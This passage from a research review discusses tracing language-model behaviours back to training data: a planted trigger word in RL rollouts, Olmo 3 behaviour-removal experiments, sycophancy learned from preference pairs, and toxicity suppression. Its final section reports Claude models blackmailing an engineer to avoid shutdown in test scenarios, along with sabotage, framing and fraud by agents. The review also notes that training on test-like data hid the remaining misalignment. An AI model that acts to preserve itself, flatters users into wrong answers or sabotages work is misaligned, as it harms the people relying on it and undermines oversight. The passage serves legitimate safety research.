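| Rollouts: direction (chance is 0.5) | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Rollouts: gradient size only (chance is 0.5) | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Tokens: cosine with target from real answers | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| Tokens: cosine with artificial target | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

For single rollouts, direction was no better than guessing in the first run but somewhat better in the other two. Gradient size did well in the first and third runs but not in the second. When Nautiyal repeated the test with new rollouts from the second run's saved model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is close to guessing. A researcher who had done only one of these tests could have reported success or failure, depending on which test it was.

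The signal was more consistent in single tokens. In all three runs, the gradient of the QZXBT tokens pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from the word's occurrences in the model's real answers. The target had to come from real answers, since the gradient's similarity to an artificial one, with QZXBT placed at the start of a reply, was almost zero in two runs and somewhat negative in the third.

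This fits the earlier evidence from fine-tuning data, where harmless words in a long answer obscured the gradient of the harmful ones. A developer might do better to score short passages and then find the rollouts that contain them.

An error in an early version of the experiment shows how easily a tracing method can fail unnoticed. To save space, the program stored only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient. In this model, those entries cover the representations of only about 43 tokens, and the trigger tokens were not among them. The program still produced scores, but they left out the entries for the trigger tokens, which were supposed to provide the evidence. Nautiyal replaced the truncation with a compression method that uses every entry.

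These results cover one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word, so they do not show that tracing single rollouts is impossible. The per-rollout tests also covered only one point in training and one of the gradient methods. Nautiyal recommends that before anyone claims success, their method should outperform the control for gradient size and the ranking by probability, and its results should hold up over several training runs and several sets of rollouts.

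A planted word is also unusually easy to find. Searching the rollouts for "QZXBT" and keeping those with high rewards would have found nearly all of the right ones without any gradients, much as OpenAI searched for "goblin". Tracing would be more useful for a habit with no distinctive words, such as flattery, but the token-level signal may disappear when the behaviour is spread over a whole answer. Nautiyal leaves this open, and cites work that found sycophancy spread across an entire preference set.

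## When removing the traced data does not remove the behaviour

Xiao and Aranguri removed most of OLMo 2's harmful compliance by deleting 8% of its preference pairs. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried the same method on Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. They traced seven behaviours to the examples that seemed most responsible, deleted those examples and trained again. Only one of the seven behaviours clearly changed.

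### Seven behaviours in Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee could not afford to repeat the full SFT stage many times, so they built a small version of it. They took the 7-billion-parameter model as it stood after midtraining and fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data with the same mix of subjects. Then they looked for things the fine-tuned model did more than the midtrained one, and settled on these:

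- using bold text and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- bringing up ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

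They ranked the training examples in four ways. The first was a probe trained on answers that Olmo 3 32B wrote to show either a lot of the behaviour or none. The second was an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which gave each example a score from −5 to 5. For the third, adapted from Goodfire's work on OLMo 2, they measured how SFT had shifted the model's activations on questions that bring out the behaviour, and looked for training examples with a similar shift. The fourth was EK-FAC. They removed the top 10% of each ranking, and in a second round the top 25%, and retrained from the midtrained model each time. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random examples.

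Removing the traced examples clearly reduced refusals, but for the other behaviours it generally did no better than removing random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples, or about 50, contained the word "valid" along with a word like "feeling" or "concern". Yet after Rosser and Lee removed 2,500 examples, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

Removing the probe's picks for ethical frameworks was the one apparent success. But the retrained model also scored like the midtrained one on every other behaviour, so the run had probably failed to produce a working assistant. Removing more and more of the LLM judge's picks for the both-sides behaviour did reduce it, but no faster than removing data at random, so the amount of data removed seemed to matter more than which data it was.

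The researchers also tried editing the training examples. Bold text is easy to find because a pair of asterisks marks each end, so they deleted those asterisks. The share of answers with bold text did not fall. This is the oddest result in the study, and the experiment is worth repeating.

### A control in which the methods worked

To check whether the tracing methods were at fault, Rosser and Lee ran them on a dataset where they knew which examples caused the behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat. Each method then picked 6,000 examples to remove.

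| Examples removed | Risky examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC's picks | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method's picks | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe's picks | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge's picks | 5,837 | 0% |

Removing the examples flagged by the judge worked as well as removing all the examples labelled risky, and the probe came close. EK-FAC hardly beat random removal. Each rate comes from at most 800 answers, so the gap between the two (13.94% and 12.15%) is only about one standard error. EK-FAC's failure on the seven behaviours is therefore weak evidence about whether those behaviours have traceable sources, and the failures of the judge and the probe are stronger evidence.

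The control was also a much easier problem. Half of the data was harmful, all of the harmful data came from one source on one subject, and the researchers removed half of the dataset instead of 10% or 25%. The result shows that the methods can find a large, distinct block of harmful data, but they might still miss a few dozen scattered examples.

The judge's instructions may also have hurt its performance. Apart from the scoring rubric, the judge had the same instructions for every behaviour, which were to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and avoiding disagreement. That makes some sense when the behaviour is validating feelings, but much less when it is using bold text.

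### Already there, or taught by everything?

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. One is that the midtrained model already had most of these behaviours as part of an assistant persona, and SFT only made it adopt that persona more reliably. In a simple version of this idea,

$$P(\text{behaviour})=P(\text{acts as an assistant})\times P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{acts as an assistant}).$$

The midtrained model gave a usable, assistant-like answer 14.5% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 49% of the time. If 60% of those answers present both sides, before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the overall rate of two-sided answers rises from 8.7% to 29.4%, even though SFT has taught the model nothing about presenting both sides. Deleting the two-sided SFT examples would hardly lower that rate, because the remaining examples still teach the model to act as an assistant.

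Several experiments support this. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, most of the behaviours still appeared. Bold text and validation of feelings were weaker than after fine-tuning on the full mix, and refusals did not increase. They also started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," to get it to answer like an assistant. This made it behave more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours it closed the gap entirely, but it had no effect on refusals.

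In another test, the researchers took answers from the official Olmo 3 model, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had the midtrained model continue them. They concluded that most of the behaviours were already present before SFT, but that SFT had taught the model to refuse and to validate feelings. The earlier behaviours plausibly came from Tülu 3, an instruction dataset that was part of the midtraining data and that the developers later reworked for SFT.

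The other explanation is that SFT does teach the behaviours, but every example contributes a little. The coding result also fits this explanation. If other models wrote the coding answers, those answers may faintly reflect those models' behaviour, as in subliminal learning. Validating feelings fits the first explanation poorly, because SFT seems to have taught it, yet removing the traced examples did not remove it.

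To separate the explanations, Rosser and Lee started again from a model without midtraining and trained it four times as long. It developed mostly the same behaviours. They repeated the removal test for two of these behaviours, and it worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at 10%. This suggests that midtraining was part of the problem. But models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants in general, so some of the improvement may just reflect worse training. Rosser and Lee lean towards the first explanation but say confirming it would take more work.

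Refusal behaved like a skill learned from specific training examples. Adding back the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal to the coding-only data made the model refuse again. This is good evidence that those examples are sufficient to restore refusal, but it would be stronger with a comparison to a random quarter of the dataset, which would probably also contain quite a few refusals.

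The small training run limits all of these conclusions. The official Olmo 3 model, trained on far more data, gave usable answers 98% of the time, twice as often as the small version. Full SFT may teach behaviours that training a LoRA adapter on 25,000 examples can only draw out of the existing model. If so, filtering might work better with full SFT. But the extra data may also contain even more redundant sources, in which case filtering might work worse. The tests could also easily have missed a modest benefit from filtering, because a rate measured on 100 answers has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

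### Sycophancy across a whole preference set

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a better-documented case in which no small set of examples contains the cause of the behaviour. The starting observation comes from the official versions of Olmo 3 7B, so the doubts about small training runs do not apply to it.

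The test begins with a factual multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The *sycophantic agreement rate* is how often the model switches to a wrong answer. It rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO), then stayed about the same through reinforcement learning.

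The preference data contains nothing that looks like this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. In those 11, both answers go along with the user's request. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the accepted answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was accepted only 10.6% of the time. If anything, training on the visible content of the data should have taught the model to correct people.

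The researchers then applied Xiao and Aranguri's probe method, which had worked on OLMo 2. They removed up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs, twice as many as Xiao and Aranguri had removed from a larger dataset, but sycophancy did not fall. They also tried scoring each pair by how much an instruction to be sycophantic would change a model's preference between the two answers. With the standard Olmo settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones.

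The cause turned out to be the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This is called *delta learning*, because the model being trained is supposed to learn from the difference in quality. But Qwen3-32B also gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B on the sycophancy test.

DPO behaves as if it were learning a reward, and if one model $C$ writes every accepted answer and another model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

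$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that each model would write the answer $y$. The model learns to prefer whatever Qwen3-32B is more likely to write than Qwen3-0.6B. When a user objects to a correct answer, giving in is 22.5 times as likely from the larger model, so this reward favours it by about $\ln 22.5\approx3.1$. No training pair has to show it. The argument does assume that the model extends the reward to situations unlike its training prompts, which the formula alone cannot guarantee.

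The experiments suggest that a model's sycophancy depends largely on how much the two writers of its training pairs differ in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with different pairs of writers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The rate was 35% with the original delta-learning pairs and 0.6% with the labels reversed. Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

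A random sample of about 75,000 delta-learning pairs was enough to produce as much sycophancy as the full dataset, which shows why filtering failed. Blank and colleagues point out that a developer could therefore delete over 70% of the dataset without reducing the behaviour, but this holds only if the remaining data comes from the delta-learning half. Training on the other half, in which GPT-4.1 had judged answers from a pool of 23 models, increased sycophancy less than half as much.

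So the cause is spread out across examples but quite concentrated by source. The most effective repair of OLMo 2 also filtered by source, dropping every pair that included an answer from certain models. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing models with similar levels of sycophancy to write the answers, or drawing on a large pool of models. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

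*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), by contrast, finds that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of pretraining and SFT, and that preference training often adds little or nothing. Its benchmarks measure sycophancy differently, but the effect of preference training also varies between models. Blank and colleagues themselves found that the official DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3 8B, which used only judged answers. When they rebuilt the model's preference data by delta learning, the rate of sycophancy more than doubled.

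The evenly spread signal may also be specific to delta learning. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences and found that people preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but often where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree depended on the subject and on whether the user's claim was true. Pressure concentrated in certain kinds of conversation should be easier to filter out, though the finding is about the data and does not show this.

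### Contributing is different from being worth removing

Nearly every delta-learning pair probably contributed to Olmo 3's sycophancy, yet removing tens of thousands of them had no effect on it. Such failures therefore do not prove that the tracing methods picked the wrong data. Matlin and colleagues separate the questions that get confused here and set out what kind of evidence each needs.

| Question | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
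|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour | Whether that data will matter in a later training decision |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the data and comparing possible explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern |
| Does the pattern predict new results? | Predictions checked on fresh evidence | What changing the training data would do |
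| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of the model's internals | Which data to use next |

The first and fourth rows matter most for repair, but influence scores address only the first. They estimate the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, so even accurate scores can be useless for predicting what happens when a developer deletes a quarter of the data.

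Luo and colleagues tried deleting the influential SFT examples, doubling their weight, and giving them a range of other weights. If the scores had been a good guide to reweighting, the behaviour should have changed steadily with the weight. They found no consistent pattern, although rewriting the same examples worked.

The rows do not have to come in order. A developer can find a change that works without knowing why, and Matlin and colleagues stress that the change's success would not confirm the explanation behind it.

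### Suppressing words instead of deleting documents

The experiment on toxic language that Matlin and colleagues use as their example partly counters this pessimism. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first deleted the documents that EK-FAC had ranked highest, which barely helped. They then changed both the tracing and the intervention.

The problem was partly that documents often ranked highly because of punctuation and common words such as "the", which have nothing to do with toxicity. The researchers therefore subtracted the influence on non-toxic text from the influence on toxic text, and scored each token separately. They kept tokens in the top 1%, favoured documents with many of these tokens, and added one neighbouring token on each side. They stopped when they had selected 2% of the training tokens.

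They then trained a new model to avoid those tokens. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens in a document and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_j .$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the tokens that were not selected. The second has the opposite sign, so the loss falls when the model assigns the selected tokens lower probability. Setting $\lambda=0$ leaves the selected tokens out of the loss, which is the same as Rathi and Radford's loss masking, while $\lambda=1$ trains the model to avoid them.

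The results for a 410-million-parameter model show the two improvements separately. A prompt counts as toxic here if at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic. Lower perplexity is better.

| Training | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 57.5% | 20.8 |
| Documents flagged by a toxicity classifier replaced | 33.4% | 20.6 |
| Selected tokens ignored | 26% | 20.8 |
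| Selected tokens penalised | 8.5% | 21.9 |

Tracing tokens was somewhat better than screening documents with a classifier, but most of the further improvement came from the penalty. Glarou and Jaggi found something similar with medical text, where taking training steps in the opposite direction did much more than leaving the text out. It would be useful to know how well the penalty works on tokens picked by a classifier that needs little compute. Matlin and colleagues note that nobody has shown tracing to be worth the compute it needs, compared with simple token classifiers.

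Across four models, the method cut average toxicity scores by a factor of about 4 to 5 and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by a factor of about 7 to 10. The loss of fluency varied a lot. Perplexity rose by about 4% in the smallest model but by 29% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which Coalson and colleagues attribute to the small amount of training data. Penalties stronger than $\lambda=1$ caused models to repeat tokens endlessly.

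The penalty also works on a finished model. When the researchers applied it during further training on up to 800 million tokens, the share of toxic prompts fell by a factor of about 4 to 8, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. This is probably the more attractive use, since the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining.

These numbers may be a little too favourable, because the same classifier chose the toxic reference examples for the tracing and graded the outputs. With a different classifier that detects subtler toxicity, such as stereotypes, the share of toxic prompts fell by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.8. The method also needs thousands of examples of the unwanted behaviour, and the researchers do not yet consider it practical for the largest models.

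Toxic language is also a favourable case for penalising tokens, because so much of it is in particular words. Presenting both sides of an issue has no equivalent set of tokens. Bold text has its asterisks, and Rosser and Lee tried deleting them without success, but deletion is closer to ignoring tokens than to penalising them. Penalising the asterisks would be an easy and informative experiment.

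### Repair by adding data

A developer may have nothing to delete if the fault comes from something missing in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this happened with Claude 4. In fictional test scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*.

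The researchers considered three causes. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded the misbehaviour, other training might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while in the tests the model acted on its own with tools. When they ran a smaller version of the post-training, the misbehaviour declined slightly, which is the opposite of what a bad reward would produce. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it were continuing a story about another AI.

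Researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios like the ones in the tests, each offering the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined. The average rate of misbehaviour over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

Changing the answers helped much more. In the new versions, the model still declined, but it also explained why by discussing its values and the ethics of the situation. Training on these brought the rate down to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data brought it down to about 1%.

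The most efficient dataset looked nothing like the tests. In the "difficult advice" data, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of it matched the result of 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. This result depended on the quality of the answers. As the last step in producing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should behave and why. (The rules behind Anthropic's classifiers are also called a constitution, but they are separate.) Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

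| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, model declines and discusses its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewriting | about 3 million | 19% |

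The last two successful datasets looked equally good on these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. The difficult-advice model did best in the audit. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment there, and it made the remaining misalignment harder to see because the tests no longer detected it.

Another approach tries to change what the model falls back on. The researchers trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Rosser and Lee's midtrained model seems to have already had personas before SFT. If that is right, giving a model better personas before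 SFT may be more promising than searching the SFT data for the source of a bad one.

By Matlin and colleagues' standard, these experiments are good evidence that adding the data helps, but weaker evidence about why the original fault arose. Data that teaches a model not to resort to blackmail could work whether the fault came from science fiction, a bad reward or something else. The small post-training run concentrated on safety data, so it is not a strong test of whether training for other skills contributed to the fault. To establish the source, someone would have to pretrain a model without the suspected stories, as Vetter and colleagues would have needed to do for emergent misalignment.

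Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence of a repair than it seems, because Anthropic trained that model on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5, also trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Anthropic did not train the later models on that data, so their scores are better evidence of a repair, though still only for the situations that the tests cover. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.
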